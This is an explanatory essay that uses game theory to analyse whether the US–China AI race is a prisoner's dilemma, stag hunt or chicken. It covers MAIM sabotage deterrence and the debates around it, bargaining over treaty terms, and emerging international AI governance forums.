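*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies to an argument by Hunter Ash, who describes himself as very far from the AI safety camp. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that in the safety camp's view, building a superintelligence means "firing" it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that mutual restraint could not work unless the probability of doom were "well north of 50%".

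The post's model is simple enough to check this. If neither side builds, nothing happens, and both get 0. A side that builds alone is sure to get there first, and if both build, each has an even chance. Whoever wins loses control of its AI with probability *q*. Count victory as 1, defeat as −1 and disaster as −*k* for everyone. Then:

- T = (1 − *q*) − *qk*
- R = 0
- P = −*qk*
- S = −(1 − *q*) − *qk*

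R exceeds T when *q* is greater than 1 / (1 + *k*). Ash's 50% is therefore correct if disaster is as bad as victory is good. The game becomes a stag hunt above a 10% risk if disaster is nine times as bad, and above a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

This conclusion depends on two premises. The first is the size of *k*, about which people can differ enormously even when they agree on the probability of disaster. The second is that restraint means nobody builds, so a state that joins in restraint no longer has to fear defeat. The RAND model does not include that outcome.

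Even in a stag hunt, each side still needs enough assurance that the other will cooperate. The assurance threshold in this model is (1 − *q*) / *qk*. With *k* = 9, it is 100% at the point where the game becomes a stag hunt and falls to 44% when *q* is 20%. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, though it argues that a treaty would not, strictly speaking, need enforcement once each side was sure of the other.

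*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a compatible result but starts from a less hopeful game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

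### Governments may not see the danger that way

The simplest objection is that governments set *c* too low. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the game is a prisoner's dilemma because defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misaligned AI is a future one. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, any country that pauses alone loses security by this measure, and each country does less safety work than would be best for all.

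But the measure contains no term for catastrophe, so it could not have produced a stag hunt however great the danger. The contrast between immediate and prospective risks is also doubtful for superintelligence. A rival can use a superintelligence to dominate the world only once one has been built, and by then the risk of losing control of it is just as immediate. The contrast is more convincing for systems that exist today, which can already give a rival an edge in espionage or cyberattack. A government that thinks mainly about today's systems may well treat *c* as small.

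Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, raises a different difficulty, which is that a shared disaster may not affect the choice at all. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, that it has an even chance of being safe, and that each side loses 200 in a disaster. Ignoring the cost of development, a government that deploys first expects 50 − 100 = −50. If it lets its rival deploy first, it expects −100. If the loss from disaster doubles to 400, the figures become −150 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 50. The expected loss from disaster is the same whoever deploys first, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which a government deploys despite expecting a loss, and shows that this range widens as the disaster gets worse.

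Each government would prefer an agreement that nobody deploys, which is worth 0, to any of these results. Tan deliberately leaves that option out. He explains that the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, while his own covers a race already under way, in which the rival is assumed to accelerate. In the terms used here, he has shown that P exceeds S whatever the value of *c*, which is also true in a stag hunt. His result therefore explains why states would find it hard to leave the bad equilibrium, but it doesn't show that there is no good one. Tan also predicts that a smaller AI disaster would not work as a warning, because the prize would still be there. That seems right if the warning only makes each government more afraid, but it could still help if it convinced each that the other was about to stop.

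Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race. If one number in the example changes, so that a government thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, deploying first is better by 80 with disaster at 200 and by 100 with disaster at 400. The more this government fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to deploy before its rival. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Musk.

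The premium matters only if the rival is going to deploy. At 60% safety and a disaster of 200, deploying while the rival holds back is worth −20, and holding back too is worth 0. A government facing these payoffs should want a treaty, because it would stop the rival's dangerous project without the government deploying a dangerous AI of its own. If the government rated its own AI 90% safe, however, deploying alone would be worth 70, and racing would again be the dominant strategy. If both rivals believe their own AI is the safer one, at least one of them must be wrong.

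### What if defeat is as bad as extinction?

A government may also consider rule by its enemy almost as bad as human extinction. Katzke and Futerman concede this point with an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will build, because the 10% risk is smaller than the 20% risk.

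Arthur Compton, a physicist on the atomic bomb project, ranked such outcomes differently. Recalling the fear that the first test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. But Katzke and Futerman don't want their argument to depend on governments sharing his view, and it doesn't have to. In their example, the game is still a stag hunt, with a very high threshold for cooperation. The United States would hold back if it thought China was at least 90% likely to do so, but it races because it puts the likelihood at 80%.

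The LessWrong model behaves the same way. With *q* at 20% and *k* at 9, lowering the payoff for defeat from −1 to −9, as bad as disaster, raises the threshold from 44% to 80%. T and R don't change, because in that model a state can't be defeated by a restrained rival, whether or not it builds.

The RAND model is less reassuring, because restraint in it only slows AGI down. At *c* = 3, once B falls below −5, the gain from improving one's chances of winning exceeds the danger, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Fear of losing can therefore remove the case for an agreement to slow down. An agreement to stop can still make sense, provided that each side can trust the other to comply.

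### When the two sides judge the danger differently

Disagreement about the size of the danger can prevent restraint even if both states see some danger, a problem that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* leaves to future work. Suppose that a worried state puts *c* at 3 and an unworried one puts it at 1. With the worried state's payoff first, the game is:

| | Unworried state restrains | Unworried state races |
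|---|---|---|
| **Worried state restrains** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 6.6 |
| **Worried state races** | 4.6, 3.4 | 3, 5 |

The worried state has the payoffs of a stag hunt, but its unworried rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is the rival's dominant strategy. The worried state can foresee this and races too, because racing gives it 3 and holding back alone gives it 1.4. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although both states would prefer mutual restraint. Making the worried state more afraid does not change this. Even at *c* = 30, it would lose 1.6 by holding back alone.

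Evidence that raised the unworried state's estimate above 1.6 would restore the stag hunt, and a bargain might too. The unworried state gains only 0.6 by racing against a restrained rival, while the worried state would gain 3 if both stopped racing. If the worried state paid its rival 1 for as long as both held back, R would be 5 for the worried state and 7 for the unworried one. Each would then do 0.4 better under mutual restraint than by racing alone, and each would have an assurance threshold of 80%. But the unworried state would have a reason to understate its fears, since doing so might earn it the payment.

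Governments can't see each other's estimates, so they may race even when both are worried. Suppose that both states put *c* at 3, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other does, and otherwise expects it to put *c* at 1 and race. Each then sees at most a 50% chance that the other will hold back. It needs a 53% chance to hold back itself, so both race. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is worried, restraint becomes possible, but each must also be 89% sure that a worried rival would hold back. Abraham and colleagues therefore ask for common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each government knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

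## When is the rivalry a game of chicken?

In the RAND model, the danger *c* is the same whether one country races or both do, but a second racer may add to it. Two hurried projects give AI two chances to escape control, and Armstrong and colleagues showed how a close follower can lead a team to drop precautions it would otherwise keep. If a second racer adds enough danger, a state does best to hold back when its rival is determined to race, and the game is chicken. Chicken can also arise when a state threatens to stop its rival's project by force, since carrying out the threat could start a war that neither side wants.

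### When a second racer adds danger

Suppose that one racer costs both countries 1, as before, but two racers cost them 3. This is an extension of the RAND model. With the other numbers unchanged (A = 10, B = 2, *x* = 0.3), the payoffs are:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **A races** | 6.6, 3.4 | 3, 3 |

Racing against a restrained rival still pays (6.6 against 6), but racing against a racer no longer does (3 against 3.4). The threshold of 1.6 from the original example now applies twice, once to the danger that the first racer creates and once to the danger that the second adds:

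| | Second racer adds less than 1.6 | Second racer adds more than 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer adds less than 1.6** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **First racer adds more than 1.6** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

So two governments could agree that an all-out race would be terrible and still be in any of these games. Which game they are in depends on how much of the danger one racer would create alone.

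In chicken, a state that trusts its rival to show restraint has a reason to race. With these payoffs, a state does better by restraining itself only if it thinks its rival is less than 40% likely to do the same. A convincing promise of restraint, which would help in a stag hunt, therefore encourages the rival to race. Each side gains instead by visibly committing to race, like a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver. If the rival gives way, the committed state gets 6.6 and the rival 3.4. If both commit before either notices, each gets 3. If neither can commit and each chooses at random with the equilibrium odds, both race 36% of the time and each averages 4.44, well below the 6 they would get from mutual restraint.

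A real commitment would have to be visible and hard to reverse. Large purchases of chips are visible, but a government can put chips to other uses, so the purchases are better evidence that it could race than that it will. A leader who has promised voters victory in the AI race may find it harder to back down.

The more worried government is at a disadvantage. Suppose one state expects to lose 3 from the danger if both race, while its rival expects to lose only 2. The rival prefers to race whatever the other state does, because mutual racing is now worth 4 to it and holding back alone only 3.4. The more worried state can foresee this, so it holds back. In the stag hunt, a worried state facing an unworried rival raced too, because its own restraint did nothing to reduce the danger. Here its restraint does reduce the danger, and the rival can exploit that. Both governments therefore have a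 reason to sound less worried than they are.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A state that expects to lose everything may not accept S. It may threaten to stop the rival's project, but carrying out the threat could be suicidal if the rival has nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) describes the same puzzle in the Cold War. Once each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, neither could credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, so it was hard to see how either could coerce the other.

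Schelling's answer was "threats that leave something to chance". A state can't credibly threaten to destroy itself, but it can credibly take a step that makes a catastrophe somewhat more likely, because events in a crisis are never fully under anyone's control. In this contest, called brinkmanship, each side in turn either quits or accepts a little more risk, hoping the other will find the danger intolerable first. Brinkmanship doesn't require reckless leaders. In Powell's account, states are very reluctant to raise the risk, and do so only because they are even more reluctant to back down.

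Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail. Resolve is higher when the state has more to gain by winning or more to lose by giving way, and lower when the catastrophe would be worse. If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute state would eventually have to back down and does better to do so at the start. Crises occur only when the states are unsure which is more resolute and each may think it will outlast the other. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* questions this account, arguing that human emotions bring chance into bargaining in ways that a rational model would not predict.

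### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang applied deterrence to the AI race. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival project that endangers their survival, whether because the rival would control a superintelligence or because it would fail to. The interaction has five steps:

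1. The leader bids for dominance, for instance by setting a huge number of AI systems to design their own successors with almost no human involvement.
2. The follower detects the bid, or fails to.
3. The follower threatens to disrupt the project unless the leader stops.
4. If the leader continues, the follower either carries out the threat or holds back. It can begin with covert interference and go as far as an open military attack.
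5. After an attack, the leader gives up, tries to carry on, or retaliates.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that under MAIM the follower threatens to act before the leader succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The threat therefore doesn't depend on the follower surviving a first strike, or on the leader knowing who sabotaged it.

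Whether the follower would really act at step 4 depends on what it expects at step 5. Its threat is credible if

risk of war × cost of war < chance that sabotage works × chance that the bid would have succeeded × loss from the leader's victory.

Suppose that if the leader won, it would gain 40 and the follower would lose 40, and that each would lose 100 in a war. The leader's bid has an 80% chance of success if the follower holds back, and sabotage would halve that chance. Leaving aside the risk of war, sabotage would therefore reduce the follower's expected loss from 32 to 16. The follower should sabotage the bid if doing so carries less than a 16% risk of war, because the expected loss from war would then be smaller than the 16 saved.

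The leader makes a similar calculation. If it goes ahead knowing that the follower will attack, it still has a 40% chance of winning, and that chance is worth 16. If it loses 5 when its project is stopped, its expected loss from being stopped is 2.5, which leaves 13.5. It should go ahead if the risk of war is below 13.5%.

These two percentages measure the two states' resolve. If sabotage carries a 5% risk of war, the follower would attack but the leader would bid anyway, so the threat is credible but doesn't deter the leader. At 15%, the follower would still attack but the leader would give up its bid, so deterrence works. At 25%, each would rather yield than accept the risk of war, and the game is chicken. The follower could then try brinkmanship, starting with milder steps and gradually raising the risk in the hope that the leader would reach its limit first.

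A small change in how well sabotage works can reverse the balance:

| Chance that sabotage stops the bid | Follower's resolve | Leader's resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 28.3% |
| 50% | 16% | 13.5% |
| 80% | 25.6% | 2.4% |

The follower is the more resolute of the two only if sabotage works at least 46% of the time. Nobody has tried to stop a superpower's AI programme, so the two governments could easily disagree about how often sabotage would work, and each could believe that the other would back down. Powell expects crises to come from this uncertainty.

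### Would sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would work well now because frontier development needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and put a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, takes the opposite view. A developer can restore a damaged model from its last sound copy, and an attack would probably reach only part of the developer's hardware. In the war games it describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but this slowed both projects without stopping them. If sabotage only causes delay, a follower that wants to deter the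 leader has to threaten something beyond the project itself. MIRI considers threatening such punishment much more likely to lead to escalation than threatening to make the project fail.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a determined state could spread its computing over many sites or put it underground. Dispersal would also leave the follower with fewer mild options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum otherwise favor deterrence because it slows both sides down, but they warn that it would become dangerously unstable if projects could resist all covert interference and only missiles remained. In the example, the follower's first step might then carry a risk of war above its 16% limit.

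Even a follower that could stop the project might not dare to. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the leader can in turn deter sabotage, and cite a 2018 American policy document that allowed for a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of sabotage isn't credible at all, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. His objection is strong against a threat to destroy the whole industry, but weaker against a threat to a single project that depends on a few very large sites.

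Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one that suffers an attack, so it may as well continue. This is why the example assigns such a small loss to a stopped project, and why the leader's decision depends mainly on the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful without stopping the leader. It might steer the leader towards less alarming methods, or make it divert spending from research to protection. A leader that fortified its project and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions.

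In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25%. This may understate the threat's influence, because the second claim requires attacks, and perfect deterrence would involve none.

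Delaney's first claim may be the most important, because a follower that doesn't expect to be powerless has little reason to risk a war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not free states from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons, and nobody could test a disarming strike in advance. If this lowers the chance that a bid would succeed from 80% to 20%, the follower's resolve falls from 16% to 4% and the leader's from 13.5% to 1.5%. Neither should then run much risk over the project. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI, so a rival's mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still lead to an attack. He also thinks China might let the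 United States reach AGI first, expecting to steal the results and put them to better use. A government with that plan would not want to sabotage the project.

### Red lines and hidden progress

AI research can be automated gradually, which makes the change harder to recognize than a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because the leader can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja draw their red line at fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which a follower could react, and that some observers expect superintelligence to follow too quickly for a response.

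Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this interval at months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. If talks fail to settle what counts as unacceptable, they argue, the leader would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. This seems plausible if the leader correctly identifies the saboteur and the reason. But if it blames a technical fault or ordinary espionage, it learns nothing about where the line is. Secrecy may make sabotage safer for the follower, but it also makes the leader less likely to understand it.

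The follower also has to know what the leader is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on this knowledge, and that it is harder to get than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. As MIRI points out, even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after its main training, and a foreign intelligence service has to judge the leader's progress from a distance.

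Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the follower can't tie its threat to a line it can't monitor until inspections begin. The follower could threaten something else the leader values, but that would be ordinary blackmail, and the leader would have all the usual reasons to resist. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to see, but such a line would delay many of AI's benefits along with its dangers.

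### The pressure to strike early

A leader that finishes before the follower acts may be able to prevent any attack. The follower must then choose between acting now on doubtful evidence and possibly losing the chance to act. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories with near-paranoia. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither had to hurry, whereas a follower that waits under MAIM may lose its only means of defence.

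Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but they blame the AI race for that risk. A country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry and no hope of catching up, might consider preventive war even without a published theory of deterrence. They argue that agreed limits and a graduated set of milder responses would make such a war less likely. Both sides could be right, since the temptation to strike exists without MAIM, but a public doctrine could either direct states towards milder responses or make a strike seem more acceptable.

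The dispute leads to opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja would keep projects visible and vulnerable, because they think a heavily fortified race would invite panic. Mazarr would protect and disperse the data centres, and have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their societies better able to withstand AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first and however quickly it arrives.

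They disagree mainly about how much a follower stands to lose. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, none of which would give anyone absolute dominance. If so, a resilient state can safely let its rival advance, and protecting data centres removes a target without creating a new fear. But if a decisive victory is possible, protecting them takes away the follower's last way to stop its rival and gives it a reason to attack before the protection is in place.

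### When neither side gives way

In the example with a 5% risk of war, the leader bids and the follower attacks, and neither has a reason to change course. The mutual sabotage at the start of Root's model is similar. Both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is the better policy for each whatever the other does, so neither yields, whereas in chicken one of them would. MIRI's war games had much the same result.

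Root then adds several complications. "Wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse, as one would expect, but repeated play does too, which is more surprising. Oye's condition that payoffs stay steady may explain this, since a breakthrough in AI would change the payoffs.

In his last version, cooperation becomes possible again because of accumulating risks, which include misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks can restrain governments when the single shared disaster in Tan's model does not, perhaps because they build up gradually. If each round of rivalry adds to the danger, two governments that stop early avoid the risk of all the later rounds, and have something to gain from an agreement to limit who obtains the technology.

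### Does deterrence replace an agreement?

A threat of sabotage lowers T, the payoff for racing against a restrained rival. In the game with two levels of danger, T is only 0.6 above R, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if the threat lowers T by more than 0.6 on average. The resulting game then depends on how much carrying out the threat reduces S, the restrained state's payoff. If the reduction is less than 0.4, S stays above P and restraint is dominant, but if it is more, S falls below P and the game is a stag hunt.

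Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to an agreement. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations, and think that a threatened state would have a reason to open its projects to inspection. In their view, simple versions of MAIM need no treaty, but the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. Delaney also thinks that a lasting arrangement depends on verification, since a state that can't tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to break out first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the threat of sabotage as one of several possible futures for AI, and likewise says that stability depends on each side being able to see and disrupt the other's projects. It leaves open how likely such a regime is and how long it would last.

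An agreement would also make the threat safer. If both governments had agreed in advance what counts as a violation and what would follow, the leader would be less likely to mistake a limited response for the start of a war. The threat would also be safer because the follower was holding back its own projects. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, but to be much more willing to negotiate if China offered to slow down too. A follower that combined its threat with such an offer would already be proposing most of an agreement.

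Countries can also threaten force to enforce a treaty. MIRI's critique begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international ban on frontier AI development, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that broke it. The agreement would set the red line, and the threat would protect countries that held back from those that didn't. The threat would still have to be credible against a nuclear power, so each side would again have to judge the other's resolve.

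## What if states want a common rule but disagree on which one?

A treaty could set the red line for a threat of sabotage, but governments that both want a treaty may want the line in different places. Return to the dispute in which state A wants a cap on training compute and B wants a licence for each new model, and suppose that no agreement is worth 1 to each:

| | B adopts the cap | B adopts the licence |
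|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the cap** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A adopts the licence** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Monitoring doesn't help here. Neither state gains by abandoning a rule both have adopted, so neither needs to check on the other. While they are still arguing, an inspector could only confirm that B has not adopted the cap, which B already admits.

Timing can decide which rule the states adopt. If A passes the cap into law and can't easily repeal it, B has to choose between payoffs of 2 and 1. Power also matters, because a state that loses little without an agreement can wait. A state that controls the forum can also write the first draft and leave out the licence.

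The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that disputes over global communications had this form. Governments disagreed over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of agreements that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off. They were not stuck, as in a prisoner's dilemma, with an outcome that all of them could improve on. The cap and the licence are both on the Pareto frontier. In Krasner's cases, relative power decided which point the governments reached.

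Power also helped determine whether states reached any agreement at all. They formed no regime for radio broadcasting or for remote sensing, which includes photographing the Earth from satellites. Power in these areas was unequal, and a country with satellites could take pictures without anyone's consent. States did create regimes for telecommunications and the radio spectrum, where none could get what it wanted alone. Two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even a powerful state needs others to keep off its channels.

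AI presents both kinds of problem. Access to the best chips and models resembles remote sensing, because the country that has them can largely decide who else gets them. A joint halt to frontier development is more like the radio spectrum, since either the United States or China could ruin it by racing.

### Bargaining first, enforcement second

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) objects to asking whether a problem is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. States can nearly always write a treaty in many ways, so they must first bargain over which version to adopt. Most treaties also give members some reason to cheat, so states must then enforce the one they chose.

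Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until one concedes. Read the payoffs in the table as yearly amounts. Holding out costs each state 1 a year, the difference between the worse deal and no deal, and winning is worth an extra 2 a year from then on. In the slowest equilibrium, neither side knows when the other will concede. For two equally placed states, the average wait is

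(better deal − worse deal) / [2 × discount rate × (worse deal − no deal)].

At a discount rate of 10%, a government values a benefit about 10% less for each year it has to wait, and in the slowest equilibrium the states take an average of 10 years to agree. Each state then does no better, on average, than if it had accepted the other's rule on the first day. In some other equilibria, one side concedes at once. Agreement also comes sooner when less is at stake. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is only 20% better than the worse one, and even in the slowest equilibrium the states agree within a year 63% of the time.

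The second phase is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a secret violation pays 5 a year until the other side discovers it, and that the agreement then collapses and both get 1 a year for good. The state with the worse deal has more reason to cheat, so it is the one to watch:

| Discount rate | Average wait for an agreement | Slowest discovery at which the state with the worse deal still complies |
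|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 1.4 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 2.9 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 5.8 years |

Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, as in any repeated prisoner's dilemma. But it also makes the agreement slower to reach, because a patient state cares more about getting good terms. Earlier theorists emphasized the first effect, and Fearon's main contribution was to add the second.

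Fear of catastrophe can help states both reach an agreement and comply with it. If the danger of an unrestrained race lowered the payoff for no agreement from 1 to −3, the average wait for an agreement at a 10% discount rate would fall from 10 years to 2. The state with the worse deal would also comply even if cheating took almost 10 years to discover. This assumes that both governments see the danger. In a version of the model where each state knows how much delay would hurt it but not how much it would hurt its rival, the state with less to lose holds out longer, so the less worried government is more likely to get its terms.

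A compromise worth 3 to each state would avoid the wait and be easier to enforce than either side's favourite. At a 10% discount rate, it would be enforceable even if cheating took up to 6.9 years to discover. Fearon accepts that states can usually split the difference in principle. In practice, a leader may need to win over ministries and interest groups for every new offer, and a government may delay to prove that it can do without a deal.

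States also have less reason to hold out for better terms when an agreement will not last long. A state gains little from arguing for five years over a two-year pause, so a temporary halt should be easier to negotiate than a permanent settlement. This advantage would shrink if governments expected the first terms to set a precedent for later agreements.

### Which rules?

Technical thresholds determine who bears the burden of a rule. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A follower whose largest models fell between these two figures would prefer the higher one, which would leave it free to continue. A leader whose models exceeded both would prefer the lower one, because it would also bind its rival.

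States can also seek an advantage in how a rule's terms are defined. A limit on training compute could include or exclude the training that follows a model's main run, and a state that relied heavily on this later training would want it excluded.

Britain is trying to move first on testing. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the country's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It also offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other governments. If they accept, British methods could become standard before anyone negotiates over them.

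The institute itself has told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Because no test is clearly the best, a government can more easily defend the one that suits its own companies. But a developer can run two countries' tests on the same model, so failing to agree on a test would mean duplicated work, a much smaller loss than failing to agree on a halt.

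### Which forum?

China's forum is the furthest along as a legal body. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization on July 16, 2026. The independent intergovernmental organization is based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, but names neither the United States nor Britain.

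China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Beijing Daily, *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the organization had 38 founding members and confirmed that China was the first to ratify. He said the organization was still being set up and promised that it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (Yicai, *China's Early Ratification Shows Sincerity and Commitment*, 2026).

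The British forum is still a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

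None of these is a limit on how capable AI may become. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain is presenting itself as an honest broker. But brokers still influence the agenda. Britain's draft gives more attention to loss of control, while China's organization gives more to access.

The United Nations has the widest membership, but the AI bodies it has created so far cannot impose rules. General Assembly resolution 79/325, of August 2025, set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A month later, a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized global governance of AI. The United States has preferred to work with groups of partners, such as Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for chips and other AI infrastructure.

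A state can join more than one of these forums. China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia belong to the G20 and have signed the Shanghai agreement, so they could accept both sets of rules if the two were compatible. The payoffs in the table apply only where joining one arrangement rules out the other, or where a necessary member refuses to take part.

That second possibility is the greater problem for restraint. Fearon notes that in talks among many states, a government that holds out risks being excluded when the others make a deal. When Britain stalled over Europe's single market in the 1980s, France and Germany could credibly threaten to go ahead without it. That threat doesn't work against a state the agreement needs. Nobody can halt frontier AI while excluding the United States or China, so each can hold out without fear of being excluded. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski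 (2026) also considers both countries necessary to Britain's plan. The 2026 US–China dialogue avoids the contest over forums, but the two governments would still have to agree on rules and shares.

### Which shares, and frozen at what level?

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 2. Cutting both by half leaves them with 5 and 1, which preserves the leader's five-to-one advantage. A common ceiling of 4 takes 6 units from the leader and none from the follower. Both rules treat the two sides equally in some sense, so each side can sincerely call the rule it prefers fair.

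A freeze on capabilities raises the same problem. In the RAND stag hunt with *c* = 3 (T = 4.6, R = 6, P = 3, S = 1.4), R is the same for both states. But a freeze at today's levels would keep the leader ahead, so R would be higher for the leader than for the follower. Leave the other payoffs alone and vary only the terms:

| R for leader, follower | Leader's assurance threshold | Follower's assurance threshold |
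|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 53% | 53% |
| 7, 5 | 40% | 80% |
| 8, 4 | 32% | None: racing is dominant |

If the payoffs are 7 and 5, both states still have stag hunt preferences, but the follower needs twice as much confidence in its rival as the leader does. If they are 8 and 4, the follower prefers the freeze to mutual racing but would do even better by breaking it, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

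The follower might propose to freeze only after it has caught up, which would be worth 5 to the leader and 7 to itself. Both states would do better under either freeze than under mutual racing, which gives each 3. The stag hunt therefore contains a second game, with the same form as the dispute between the cap and the licence. The two governments could trust each other completely and still continue to race because each rejects the other's version of the freeze.

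When a state holds out for better terms, an observer could easily mistake this for deadlock. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that American officials in the 1950s had deadlock preferences, meaning that they preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach with the Soviet Union. Fearon thinks they were holding out. In 1955 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". On Fearon's reading, Dulles wanted the race to end eventually, but on better terms. Harrison Wagner's advice to suspect deadlock first therefore needs a qualification, because a state that refuses every current offer may be waiting for a better one.

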